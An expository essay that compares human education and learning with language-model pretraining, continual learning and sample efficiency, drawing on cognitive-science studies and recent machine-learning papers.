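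In one of these problems, a 37-year-old villager was told that all bears in the far north, where there is snow, are white, and that Novaya Zemlya is in the far north. Asked what colour the bears there were, he replied that he had only ever seen a black bear. Pressed to answer from the words alone, he said that only somebody who had been there could tell. A young Uzbek who was listening immediately gave the expected answer, white. When the problem was about cotton, a familiar crop, some villagers also refused to answer at first, but after a long discussion they reluctantly agreed that it could not grow in cold, damp England.

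Luria's team also asked people which of four objects did not belong with the rest. A peasant called Rakmat, shown a hammer, a saw, a hatchet and a log, would not leave out the log because he thought tools were useless without wood. He agreed that the other three were tools but still wanted to keep the log. People with only a year or two of schooling sorted such objects into categories.

Luria concluded that the villagers reasoned very well about practical matters but had not learned to use the syllogism, an argument that draws a conclusion from two premises, to think about anything else. *One question, two answers, three interpretations* quotes the intelligence researcher James Flynn, who uses the same interviews to argue that reasoning about purely hypothetical situations is a modern habit.

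Cole and Scribner (1974), in *Culture and Problem Solving*, warned that answers to logic problems do not directly reveal how people reason. Researchers first have to find out how people understand the problem. The man who would not discuss the bears refused to accept a stranger's premise, but he reasoned correctly from his own, which was that only people who have seen the bears can say what colour they are. He had not seen them, so he could not say.

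Later experiments support this reading. *Reasoning From Unfamiliar Premises* reports a test of two groups of adults, one that had never been to school and could not read and one with limited schooling. Both groups relied on their own experience, as Luria's villagers had, when given problems with unfamiliar or false premises and only a minimal prompt. When the experimenters asked them to imagine that the premises were about a distant planet, both groups reasoned accurately and justified their answers from the premises. Dias, Roazzi and colleagues (2005), in *Logical reasoning and fantasy contexts*, found that presenting problems as make-believe removed the difference between five-year-olds with and without experience of school.

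The unschooled adults could therefore already reason from premises. They lacked the exam convention of accepting whatever the question says, and one sentence was enough to teach it. This is good evidence that people can take up a new kind of task with little instruction. But a missing convention does not explain everything that unschooled people find difficult. Kroupin and colleagues point out that children who clearly understood the word-list task still remembered fewer words.

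### Growing up without reading or early language

Luria's unschooled villagers also could not read, so his interviews cannot separate the effects of reading from those of school. Kurvers (2017), in *Situated learning and logic*, lists six studies in which non-literate adults based between 14% and 30% of their answers on the premises. In most of these studies, literate adults did so 66% to 100% of the time. The exception is a study of the Vai, a people of Liberia who have their own script and usually learn it outside school. In that study, reading alone made almost no difference. Those who could not read based 27% of their answers on the premises, those who could read only the Vai script 29%, and those who had been to school 50%.

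Learning to read seems to change how people think about speech. In 1979, José Morais and colleagues asked adults in rural Portugal to remove the first sound from a made-up word. People who had never learned to read mostly failed, even though the task uses only sounds and they had spoken Portuguese all their lives. People from the same background who had learned to read as adults mostly succeeded.

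Other abilities do not depend on reading or school. Mayan adults who could neither read nor use written numbers predicted the outcomes of random draws about as well as Mayan schoolchildren and Western adults. They took proportions into account and changed their predictions when given new information.

Missing out on language in early childhood does more lasting damage than missing school. More than nine in ten deaf children have hearing parents, and many have little access to any language, spoken or signed, in their first years. Rachel Mayberry and colleagues (2002) compared deaf adults who started learning American Sign Language only when they reached school age. Those who had spoken English before becoming deaf learned to sign well, while those who had known almost no language before learning to sign did much worse, even after many years of signing. Deafness itself is not the cause, because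 deaf children whose parents sign to them from birth learn language on the usual schedule. Learning one language early seems to prepare people to learn another.

The effects extend beyond grammar. Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) studied four deaf adults in Nicaragua who had never learned a conventional language and communicated with gestures of their own. They had paid jobs and lived among people who count. When asked to lay out as many objects as they saw in front of them, they were accurate up to three but often only approximately right above that. Jennie Pyers and Ann Senghas (2009) studied other deaf Nicaraguan adults, who had learned an early form of the country's new sign language with few signs for thoughts and beliefs. These signers had trouble predicting what somebody with a mistaken belief would do. Over the next two years, they learned more signs for mental states and became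 better at these predictions.

These studies involved very few people, and a child without language also misses many conversations, stories and explanations that could have taught the same things. But in these cases, people with normal brains and decades of ordinary life still lacked abilities that most of us would hardly call learned. They also held jobs and invented their own means of communication, so they could learn a great deal without language or school.

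### How far learning transfers

Psychologists have tested whether learning one skill or subject helps with others. In 1901 Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had a few people practise estimating the areas of paper rectangles until they had become much better at it. Their estimates for larger rectangles and other shapes improved far less. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice at one task improves another only to the extent that the two have elements in common. Thorndike later studied school subjects, including Latin, which teachers had defended on the grounds that it trained the mind in general. In 1924 he compared the progress of thousands of American high school pupils on tests of thinking, and found that it hardly mattered whether they had studied Latin or something else.

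Psychologists call transfer near when the new task closely resembles the old one, and far when it does not. Susan Barnett and Stephen Ceci (2002) pointed out that "far" can mean many things, and that researchers who disagreed about whether far transfer happens were often measuring different things. They first classify what has to transfer by whether it is a fixed procedure or a general principle, whether the improvement is in speed or in approach, and whether people have to remember the idea unprompted or only carry it out. They then describe how far the new situation is from the old one in subject matter, place, time, purpose, social setting and the form the task takes. A pupil who learns about percentages in class and uses them on a worksheet an hour later shows near transfer. If the same pupil works out the interest on a loan at a bank ten years later, without anyone mentioning percentages,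 the transfer is far in most respects.

Many companies and schools have promised far transfer from chess, music or memory exercises. Giovanni Sala and Fernand Gobet examined these promises in a series of meta-analyses. The results of such studies depend heavily on what the other children do. If they carry on as usual, the trained group may gain from the attention, the novelty or the expectation of improving, rather than from the training itself. An active control group avoids this problem by taking up another new activity. The table gives the effects, in standard deviations, on abilities that the training did not cover.

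| Training | Effect with mostly weaker comparisons | Effect with an active control group |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | no significant difference in two experiments |
| Music | about 0.20 | about 0, with groups also assigned at random |
| Working memory | 0.12 | about 0 |

Almost none of the chess studies in the meta-analysis had an active control group, so Sala and Gobet ran two experiments. In the larger one, 233 children learned chess for 25 hours, learned draughts instead, or did neither. The three groups did equally well on mathematics problems afterwards. Working-memory training did improve performance on other memory tasks. The more closely a task resembled the exercises, the larger the improvement was, as Thorndike and Woodworth's explanation predicts. Training for other executive functions may have the same limits. According to *School-based language, math, and reading interventions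 for executive functions*, it seems to do little for achievement at school.

A year of school raises reasoning scores while 25 hours of chess does nothing for mathematics, probably in part because school provides far more training. Petrova notes that Massachusetts requires 900 hours of structured learning a year, or 10,800 hours over 12 years. School also covers so many subjects that a reasoning test probably overlaps with one of them. Many near transfers could then look like a single general gain, which would fit the pattern in the Scottish data. The studies of schooling also lack an active control group in Sala and Gobet's sense, because the people with less schooling did not spend the extra year on another demanding programme. Such a programme might have helped them just as much.

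People also fail to use knowledge they already have. In the early 1980s Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak asked students how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays when any beam strong enough would also destroy the healthy tissue in its path. One answer is to aim several weak beams at the tumour from different directions. About one in ten students thought of this unaided. Other students had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along several roads. About three in ten found the answer on their own, and about three-quarters found it when the experimenters suggested using the story. Most of them understood the idea well enough to apply it to the tumour problem, but did not think of it without a hint.

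### What people learn quickly

People often get such hints in daily life. A colleague tells a new employee that the stock system works like a spreadsheet, or friends tell a new player that the game is a kind of rummy. Experiments on far transfer usually withhold this help on purpose, so they underestimate how easily people can learn a new task when someone explains it.

Many jobs also take little time to learn. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists cashier among the occupations that require no educational qualification and usually take a month or less to learn. Electricians, by contrast, usually serve an apprenticeship of four or five years. Trainees in both jobs can already talk, count, handle objects and deal with customers. Cashiers train quickly because they need to learn very little beyond that.

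People take much longer to become good at something than to start doing it. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that nobody gets good at most things without practice, and expects a law firm partner in her fifties to beat a trainee every time. Reed also describes spending weeks preparing for Twilight Imperium, a board game that takes about 12 hours, by reading strategy advice and planning each round. The plans are usually useless within five minutes. Reed can follow the rules but still loses, because the other players do things that Reed could not have predicted from reading.

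The claim that people perform well on new kinds of task without training is false if it covers their whole lives. Adults who did not learn a language early in childhood had lasting trouble with exact numbers and with learning other languages, and many children without schooling struggled with rules that British five-year-olds follow easily. The claim is also false for expert skills like playing the violin, which rarely carry over to another field. But after a long and varied preparation, people often need only an explanation and a little practice to become competent at a further task, if it uses abilities they already have. School is only part of that preparation, since unschooled farmers also master new work and reason well about unfamiliar premises once they understand what is being asked.

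The per-task argument should therefore compare how much more training an educated adult and a pretrained network each need to learn a new task.

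## Human education and network training compared stage by stage

Comparing an educated adult with a pretrained network assumes that education and pretraining do roughly the same job. Some researchers think pretraining corresponds to childhood and school, while others think it corresponds to evolution. The view we take largely determines whether the human or the network looks like the faster learner.

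### Is pretraining a childhood or an evolution?

In the childhood mapping, researchers do the work of evolution by trying out architectures and keeping the ones that learn well, and training a network corresponds to a person's life. In a 2021 essay, the blogger gibipara92 calls this the classic view but prefers the evolution mapping, as does Buckman in *Gradient Descent Is Not Learning, But Evolution*. Both argue that pretraining slowly distils a vast amount of experience into the weights, as evolution distilled the experience of countless ancestors into DNA. On this mapping, a model's life begins when it receives a prompt.

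| In people | Childhood mapping | Evolution mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution, which changes the genome | choice of architecture and learning rule, in the code | pretraining and post-training, in the weights |
| Childhood and school, which change synapses | pretraining and post-training, in the weights | in-context learning, in the prompt |
| Learning on the job, which changes synapses | further training, if the developers do any | more in-context learning, until the conversation ends |

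Suppose a two-year-old can recognise dogs after seeing two, while a network needs thousands of pictures. If network training is compared to childhood, the network is a slow learner. If it is compared to evolution, the thousands of pictures correspond to what the child's ancestors saw, and those who were slow to recognise a wolf left fewer descendants. A fair test would then start after pretraining. One objection is that children also learn to recognise phones, which none of their ancestors saw. gibipara92 replies that people design phones to suit human hands and eyes, but accepts that people generalise beyond what their ancestors met.

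The reversal is even sharper for language. A leading model reads far more text than a person could in a lifetime, so if pretraining corresponds to childhood, the model learns language very inefficiently. If pretraining corresponds to evolution, only the prompt counts. The longest prompt Olmo 3 accepts is about 49,000 words, or two and a half days of speech for a child who hears 20,000 words a day. No baby learns much language in that time, while a model can learn the meaning of an invented sign from three examples. But the model is already fluent in English before it reads the prompt, which Buckman concedes is a weakness in the analogy.

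Another problem with the comparison to evolution is that the genome is too small to hold a trained network's weights, as Buckman again concedes. One commenter replies that the network's real core is probably much smaller than its number of weights suggests. Even so, that core would hold learned facts that no newborn inherits.

*Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds an objection to the evolution mapping based on how the two processes work. If a brain updates itself twice a second, it makes about 1.2 billion updates in 20 years, within a single generation. Death then erases what that brain learned, except what culture passes on. Gradient descent writes the contents of training documents into the network's weights. Evolution has no counterpart to this, even if a defender of the mapping treats each document as a short life in which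 the network uses the beginning to predict the rest.

Synapses and weights both hold what a learner has picked up from experience, so pretraining resembles childhood in how it stores learning. The comparison is weaker after training, because an adult's synapses keep changing, while a deployed model's weights usually stay fixed, much like a person's genome.

People may do both kinds of learning within one life. Russin, Pavlick and Frank (2025), in *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, compare weight changes to slow practice and in-context learning to working memory. A violinist may need 10,000 hours to master the instrument but can quickly work out how a mandolin is tuned. This comparison seems the most accurate. Pretraining corresponds to some of what people inherit and most of what they learn, and a prompt corresponds to what they can keep in mind or look up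 while working, which is much less than they learn in a lifetime.

### Karpathy's textbook

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, compares the stages of training to the contents of a textbook. Pretraining is like reading the exposition, which explains the subject. Supervised fine-tuning is like studying worked problems, which show how an expert reaches the answer. Reinforcement learning is like doing practice problems, which usually come with a final answer but no solution, so the student has to work out how to reach it.

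The comparison fits the main stages of Olmo 3 quite well, but the stages are less separate than it suggests. Pretraining text includes whole textbooks, with their worked problems and exercises, and the network learns to predict all of it in the same way. The order also differs, because a student using a textbook reads about one topic, does exercises on it and moves on to the next, while a network gets most of its exposition on every subject before its first round of reinforcement learning.

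A student might try a textbook problem once or twice, while a model generates hundreds to thousands of attempts at each one, according to *The data black hole at the center of AI*. A student who gets a sum wrong can look for the step that failed, but when a network gets only a final score, training takes many attempts to identify which steps helped.

Textbooks are also written for people who can already read and know why they are reading. Karpathy's comparison therefore applies to school and leaves out the years when a child learns to talk.

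### What the learner does, and who chooses the lesson

During pretraining, a network predicts text that people wrote, while a small child uses language to get things. If she asks for juice and gets milk, she learns something about how well she spoke and can try again.

*Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (Dupoux, LeCun and Malik, 2026) calls learning from observation System A and learning from action System B. The Indian Express summarizes the argument in *Why AI systems don't learn on their own*. Learning from observation handles large amounts of data well, but it cannot distinguish correlation from causation. Learning from action is grounded in real consequences, but it takes an enormous number of attempts. In animals, the two constantly support each other, since seeing well makes it easier to plan a movement and moving provides new things to see. In AI, developers combine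 them by hand in a fixed way.

Dupoux and colleagues propose a third part, System M, which would use the learner's internal signals to decide when to watch and when to act. Toddlers choose what to pay attention to and switch between watching others and trying things themselves, without help. A language model's developers choose its data and decide when each stage of training ends.

School is closer to network training in this respect, because teachers choose most of the lessons. Some training also adapts to the learner, as when the Olmo developers removed problems the model already solved too often. But a confused pupil can ask a question or go back a page, whereas a network in pretraining has no control over what it gets next.

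Networks also get feedback on their own errors later than children, who make their own sentences almost as soon as they can talk. In pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, the network always continues from text written by a person or another model, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes. It starts to learn from its own complete answers only in later stages, mainly reinforcement learning.

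### Repetition and explanation

People can often use a new fact after hearing it once. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, tested whether a network can do the same. They taught invented facts to two versions of Qwen3, an open language model, with 4 and 8 billion weights. One was that Zorvathine is a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. They then asked questions that were not in the training data, such as whether a Zorvathine vessel would stay solid while holding liquid nitrogen.

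When training only repeated the fact in two fixed formats, the model often stated the fact without answering the question. Lenient marking, which accepts this, gave scores 26 to 28 percentage points higher than strict marking. When training used 24 different examples, including rewordings, questions and consequences, the gap shrank to 3 or 4 points. Much longer training on the repeated sentence did not consistently help the model apply the fact. Teachers who ask pupils to put an idea into their own words would probably expect these results.

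The model did much better when the researchers put the fact in its prompt, without any training. It answered 91% of the questions correctly under lenient marking, compared with 4% when it had not received the fact. A pretrained network can therefore learn from an explanation, but mainly through the prompt. In training, an explanation is more text to predict, and a single pass may change the weights very little.

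### Does the order of lessons matter?

The best order of examples for people depends on what they are learning. In experiments on sorting objects into two categories, people learned 0.47 standard deviations better from blocks of similar examples than from a random mixture when a simple rule separated the categories, but 0.33 worse when there was no simple rule. In another study, people had to work out where coloured animals belonged on a grid. The colour gave one coordinate and the animal gave the other. After seeing 9 of the 25 combinations, 47 of 58 people could place the others if the examples came in blocks, and 36 of 60 could if they came in random order.

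Russin and colleagues gave networks versions of both tasks. Networks that started from random weights and learned only by changing them did better with mixed examples, whether or not the task had a simple rule. *Reconciling Shared versus Context-Specific Information in a Neural Network Model* (2023) describes the same contrast on a prediction task, where people benefited from blocks but a standard network did badly with them.

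The results changed when the networks could learn in context. Russin and colleagues first trained a network on many small tasks with simple rules and blocked examples, until it could solve new ones without changing its weights. It then did better with blocked examples, as people do, partly because its training tasks had also come in blocks. But two ordinary language models, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, also placed the animals better when the nine examples in the prompt came in blocks, and nobody had trained them for this task. When the researchers let their own network learn both in context and by changing its weights, it showed both human patterns. It learned simple rules in context, and where that failed, its errors led to larger changes in the weights.

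For pretraining, the evidence that order matters is more mixed. *Beyond Random Sampling* (2025) tested whether ordered data help only because they leave out the hardest texts. Networks trained on the selected texts in random order did better than networks trained on all the texts in random order, but training on the selected texts in the planned order worked better still. *Influence-driven Curriculum Learning for Pre-training on Limited Data* (2025) ordered texts by their estimated influence on training. This order beat random order by up to 12.4 percentage points for one type of model and 4.6 for another, while recent experiments with orders designed by hand had been less successful. The study suggests that its gains may come from the mechanics of training rather than from any likeness to how children develop.

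*Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) trained models of several sizes on data in random order and in three orders based on linguistic difficulty. All the models went through the same sequence of learning phases. Ordering the data by difficulty made training more stable in small models, but the difference narrowed in larger ones. A pupil who misses addition will struggle with multiplication the following year, but a network trained on data in random order keeps seeing easy material alongside the hard, so it may be able to learn the easy patterns first without anyone ordering the material.

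### Why networks forget

Teaching one subject at a time is bad for a network that learns by updating its weights, because new training can overwrite what it learned before. Researchers have known about this problem, called catastrophic forgetting, since the 1980s.

A network with two weights can show how training on one task makes a network forget another. Its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and both weights start at 1. For question A, the inputs are 1 and 1 and the correct output is 2, which the network already gives. It is then trained only on question B, where the inputs are 1 and 0 and the correct output is 3. Because the second input is zero, gradient descent changes only w₁, raising it to 3. The network now gets B right but outputs 4 for A. Weights of 3 and −1 would give the correct output for both questions, and training that alternates between A and B would reach them.

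According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn*, brains reduce this problem by dividing learning between two regions. The hippocampus stores new memories quickly in groups of neurons that hardly overlap, while the neocortex changes slowly, more like an artificial network.

But new learning can also interfere with what people learned earlier. Holton, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Humans and neural networks show similar patterns of transfer and interference*, taught about 300 people where six plants grew on a circular map in summer and winter. The winter position was always at the same angle from the summer one, for example 120 degrees clockwise. People then learned six new plants, for which the angle was the same, 30 degrees different or 180 degrees different. Finally, the researchers tested them on the original plants. For each person, a small network went through the same sequence of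 trials.

When the second rule differed from the first by 30 degrees, networks learned it quickly but then applied it to the old plants too. When it differed by 180 degrees, they learned it more slowly and retained the first rule. People showed the same pattern on average, but less strongly. Of the 80 people in the 30-degree group who learned the second rule, 38 used it on the old plants and 42 went back to the first.

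In the first task, the researchers never revealed the winter position of one plant. The 38 people who mixed up the rules placed it with 81% accuracy, compared with 69% for the others, but they were worse at remembering individual summer positions, at 60% against 67%. Transfer may therefore come with some forgetting, in people as well as networks. *The effects of task similarity during representation learning* also found interference between partly similar tasks in both brains and networks. These were short laboratory tasks, however, and people seldom lose a whole skill because they have learned another.

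### Changing the weights of a working model

To learn on the job as a person does, a model has to retain what it has already learned while it learns something new. O'Neill and colleagues tested a simple version of this by training a model on 20 facts, one after another. At the end, the model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts when the training repeated fixed sentences, and 46% when it used varied examples.

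In another experiment, a copy of the model that had the fact in its prompt taught a copy that did not. The student kept 13% when it learned from the teacher's answers, and 27% or 31%, depending on the loss, when the teacher corrected the student's own answers. Feedback on its own errors therefore helped the student, though less than varied written examples did.

In another experiment, the researchers taught a model one fact and then ten others. How they taught the first fact made no clear difference to whether the model could still use it. The model correctly answered 8% to 9% of questions about the first fact when the later facts were taught as repeated sentences, compared with 44% to 48% when they were taught as varied examples. Some trace of a fact usually remained even when the model seemed to have forgotten it. In 54 cases where the model failed every question about a fact after repeated-sentence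 training, it still gave the sentence stating that fact a higher probability than before training. In the median case, 69% of the original rise in log-probability remained.

Some forgetting has a more technical cause. Adam, a widely used version of gradient descent, changes each weight by

step = η · m / (√v + ε)

Here m is a running average of recent gradients, v is a running average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a token rarely appears in the new text, the gradients for its output weights are tiny, but m and √v shrink together, so the steps can still be large. *A Deafening Silence* (2026) found that forgetting is concentrated in these output weights. In the seven settings where training was stable, with models of up to 12 billion weights, raising ε for the output layer alone removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting without harming learning of the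 new material. Also adding some of the old data to the training, a method called replay, raised the share removed to about 80% in one setting.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on the 8-billion-weight version of Qwen3, and none was best at everything. One method repeatedly rewrites the model's instructions without changing its weights. With this method, the model improved by almost 40% on financial questions, then lost nearly all of that gain when the instructions were rewritten for biology. Evidently, gains made through a prompt can also be lost if later edits overwrite earlier ones. Training that pulled the model towards its own previous answers was the only method that left the model at or above its starting level on all three subjects.

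The same caution was a drawback when facts changed. One test used successive versions of Wikipedia to check whether the model could update some facts and leave others alone. With the cautious method, its score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15, on a scale from 0 to 1. A form of reinforcement learning did better here but did badly at predicting share prices from company reports, where the feedback was very noisy. Notes helped in a test with an email program, where a larger model that kept a file of advice from earlier attempts completed 46.5% of three-step tasks, compared with 32.4% without the file.

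These were fairly small open models, and leading developers may have better unpublished methods. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicting that continual learning would get "solved in a satisfying way" in 2026. The public experiments show progress, but forgetting over half of 20 new facts while learning them would still be a concern in a human worker.

### Notes, context and learning on the job

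Developers also have practical reasons to keep weights fixed. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that safety reviews, test results and outside approvals all apply to one specific set of weights, and it proposes a way for a model to keep learning without changing them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* imagines a coding assistant that learns from every correction. After six months, its users would be working with a model that nobody had evaluated. Gradient Flow's *Why do our AI models stop learning the second we deploy them?* adds that companies would need ways to undo bad updates and to stop people from deliberately teaching the model something harmful.

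One alternative is to give the model a longer memory outside its weights. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Patel presents the case for this before arguing against it: new employees often need six months to become useful, and a model might become useful too if six months of experience fit in its prompt. The LessWrong post *When Memories Get Good* predicts that written notes and summaries will become a useful form of continual learning even without a theoretical breakthrough.

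Patel doubts this will be enough. A model can practise the same coding problem a thousand times, but nobody can run the same election or court case that often. A model has to learn such skills from a few real attempts, and Patel thinks storing an ever longer record of them would not scale. People compress what they learn, which also helps them generalise. Russin and colleagues found a related trade-off in their networks. When a network solved a task easily in context, it made fewer errors and its weights changed less, so it retained less once the examples were removed. Similarly, people can learn quickly by holding answers in working memory, but they then retain them less well.

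*CLaaS* (2026) tries to store what a model learns from experience in its weights. It updates the model from feedback during use and rehearses earlier experiences to reduce forgetting.

### Learning a programming language from its manual

Suppose a language model and a programmer who knows Python both have to use FORM, a language for long algebraic calculations in physics. The first task is to expand (x + y)². To do this, a FORM program has to declare x and y as symbols, define the expression, print it and finish with the line ".end". Knowing Python helps with the general idea but does not supply these rules.

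Without the manual, the programmer would probably fail, and so do language models. *LLM-Based FORM Code Generation with Verification-Driven Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested several models on 100 tasks, and none wrote a valid program, although the largest had 756 billion weights. The models had learned some of the language, since the best one completed 46.9% of a different set of self-contained problems without the manual.

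The programmer reads the first pages of the manual, tries a short program, gets an error message and looks up the command that failed. *Bridging the Knowledge Void* (2026) describes an agent that works similarly. It looks through the table of contents, opens the sections it needs, searches for related ideas and runs code to check its understanding. *No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) instead tried condensing the relevant parts of a manual into a short guide that goes into every prompt.

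Models can't always program in an unfamiliar language after only reading about it. *EsoLang-Bench* (2026) used five deliberately strange languages, including one whose programs look like Shakespeare plays. With documentation and three examples in the prompt, every leading model it tested scored zero in three of the languages, even with eight attempts per problem. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026) used four of these languages with newer agents and working interpreters. The agents adapted through metaprogramming, or writing programs that generate other programs. A human programmer might well do the same, and an employer would accept the result, though neither the programmer nor the agents would have become fluent in the language.

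The next morning, the programmer remembers most of what she learned about FORM, but the model retains none of it unless the software around it saved notes, which it can read in seconds. After six months, she rarely opens the manual and has picked up habits that she never wrote down. The model still depends on what was saved in its notes.

Its developers could instead train it on FORM programs until it no longer needs the manual. Patel's complaint that a model needs a hundred professors to learn a programming language is strongest here, because getting a skill into the weights takes many examples and may damage other skills. Once the skill is in the weights, however, every copy of the model has it, while the programmer's colleagues each have to read the manual.

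## Sample efficiency: how much data people and networks need

A learner is sample-efficient if it needs little data to reach a given level of performance. By the usual estimates, people learn language from tens of thousands of times fewer words than the leading models. In June 2026, two essayists drew opposite conclusions from this gap. Patel argues in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that people must learn in a fundamentally more efficient way. In the LessWrong essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, Samuel Knoche argues that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons and from developers having had little reason to use less data.

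### Learning curves

A learning curve plots a learner's performance against the amount of data it has received. To compare two learners, we can choose a level of performance and read off how much data each needed to reach it. If one learner needs 1,000 examples to get 80% of answers right and another needs 50,000, the first is 50 times as sample-efficient at that level. The ratio may be quite different at 95%, and the curves may even cross. *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency* (Dorner, 2021) compares algorithms for games and control tasks by the number of samples they need.

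The result also depends on where the curve starts. A curve that starts from random weights measures how much data a network needs for its first competence, while one that starts after pretraining measures how much it needs for one further skill. *Meta-learners’ learning dynamics are unlike learners’* (2019) compared ordinary networks, which can learn many kinds of thing but need a lot of data, with networks that had already trained on a family of tasks. After that training, which was long and required a lot of data, the networks could learn another task in the same family from a few examples.

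The per-task argument is mostly about further skills, but the best-known numbers are about first competence.

### Words heard and tokens read

Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 200 million tokens by adulthood. Other estimates are lower. *Increasing The Performance of Cognitively Inspired Data-Efficient Language Models* (2023) cites research suggesting that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of 12. Knoche rounds this up to 100 million. The blog post *AI Learning Efficiency* makes a deliberately generous estimate that a child who hears 100 words a minute for 12 hours every day would hear 105 million words by the age of four. The post's author thinks the real number is at least ten times lower.

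| Learner | Amount of language |
|---|---|
| Child of 12 | 24 to 100 million words |
| Adult | about 200 million tokens |
| Olmo 3 | up to 5.9 trillion tokens |
| Llama 3.1 | 15 trillion tokens |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 trillion tokens |
| Leading models, by Patel's estimate | tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens |

A model trained on 10 trillion tokens has read 50,000 times as much as an adult, and one trained on 100 trillion has read 500,000 times as much. Patel's figure of close to a million-fold is true only at the top of this range. Knoche puts the gap between a 12-year-old and a leading model at about four orders of magnitude, although the figures in the same essay give five. Estimates for children differ by a factor of about four, which is small compared with the gap.

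*AI Learning Efficiency* treats this as enough to settle the question of general intelligence. It argues that the capacity to learn is an important part of intelligence, so a system that learns badly can have only narrow abilities. But the totals in the table do not compare learners at the same level of performance. A model trained on trillions of tokens learns law, chemistry and dozens of programming languages, while a four-year-old has learned to talk. A fair comparison would measure what a network can do after reading only as much as a child has heard.

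### Models trained on a child's share of words

Every year since 2023, researchers in the BabyLM challenge have tested how well language models learn from at most 100 million words of text, or 10 million in a smaller track. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026) announces a new track for models that learn several languages. The main grammar test, BLiMP, has 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

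Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant*, syntax learning, compared the results so far.

| Learner | Words in the training text | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 100 million | 75% |
| GPT-BERT | 10 million | 81% |
| GPT-BERT | 100 million | 86% |
| Individual adults | | about 90% |

GPT-BERT learns both to predict the next word and to fill in missing ones. With this change and a better architecture, it outscored GPT-2 after training on a tenth as much text. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winners of the challenge's first round did better on its tests than Llama 2, which was trained on about 15,000 times as many words. *AI Learning Efficiency* therefore goes too far, at least for most of English grammar, in claiming that today's methods cannot learn language from mere millions of tokens.

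The models do much worse on the constructions that linguists consider most revealing. Bazin and colleagues found that models trained on 10 million or 50 million words did hardly better than chance on tests of how questions are formed. Children have roughly adult grammar by age five, after about 50 million words. The models also had advantages that children lack. Most went through their text 3 to 10 times. GPT-BERT's winning version took a third of its text from Cosmopedia, which a much larger language model had written, so it benefited indirectly from that model's training.

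Another result suggests that the models do not learn as children do. Bazin and colleagues found that GPT-2 models trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children scored the same on BLiMP as those trained on 4.3 million words of Wikipedia. A toddler could not learn to talk from encyclopaedia articles. However, Futrell and Mahowald warn against treating the limits of present models as limits of all possible models.

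The small models' failure to develop reliable in-context learning matters more for the per-task argument. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers wanted to replace some tests that require further training with tests that require only a prompt, but gave up because in-context learning did not develop reliably on so little text. The paper cites earlier research in which the network components that in-context learning relies on appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, or 12 to 25 times as much language as Patel's adult has met. A person can follow a new instruction long before meeting that much language, so the human advantage on this measure is real, though far smaller than 50,000-fold.

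A child also sees what people are talking about. In 2024 Wai Keen Vong and colleagues trained a network on 61 hours of recordings from a camera that one child wore on his head between the ages of 6 and 25 months, about 1% of the time he was awake. The network started with no knowledge of language and learned to match video frames with 37,500 transcribed utterances. Given a word such as "ball" and four pictures from the recordings, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It did less well on pictures of objects the child had never seen. The study shows that a fairly general network can learn the meanings of some common words from a small part of one child's experience, though it did not test whether the network would learn to talk if trained on all of that experience.

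### Does sensory experience close the gap?

Knoche argues that counting words leaves out most of what a child learns from. A child who hears "zebra" while somebody points at one can already tell animals from objects and stripes from spots, so she only needs to attach a word to something she can pick out. A model trained on text alone has to work out what a zebra is from other words.

In 2024 the computer scientist Yann LeCun estimated how much data a child receives through the eyes. The two optic nerves have about 2 million fibres between them. LeCun assumed that each carries 10 bytes a second, and that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours:

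2,000,000 fibres × 10 bytes per second × 16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes

A text corpus of 10 trillion tokens takes up 2 × 10¹³ bytes at 2 bytes per token, so the child has received 57 times as much data.

LeCun's assumed rate of 80 bits a second per fibre is too high. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues measured how much information guinea pig retinas send to the brain in response to natural scenes. From this they estimated that a human retina, with about a million fibres, sends about 10 million bits a second, or 10 bits a second per fibre. Knoche uses this rate, and also counts the second eye as only a fifth of an eye, because both eyes see much the same scene.

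| | LeCun's assumptions | Knoche's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Bits per fibre per second | 80 | 10 |
| Bits per second, both eyes | 160 million | 12 million |
| Total by the age of 12 | about 4,000 terabytes | about 300 terabytes |

A current training corpus of 40 trillion tokens takes up 80 terabytes at 2 bytes per token. By that measure, a 12-year-old has seen about four times as much data as a model trained on that corpus, or about 15 times as much if the text is compressed. Knoche concludes that the amounts of data for the child and the model are roughly within a factor of ten of each other.

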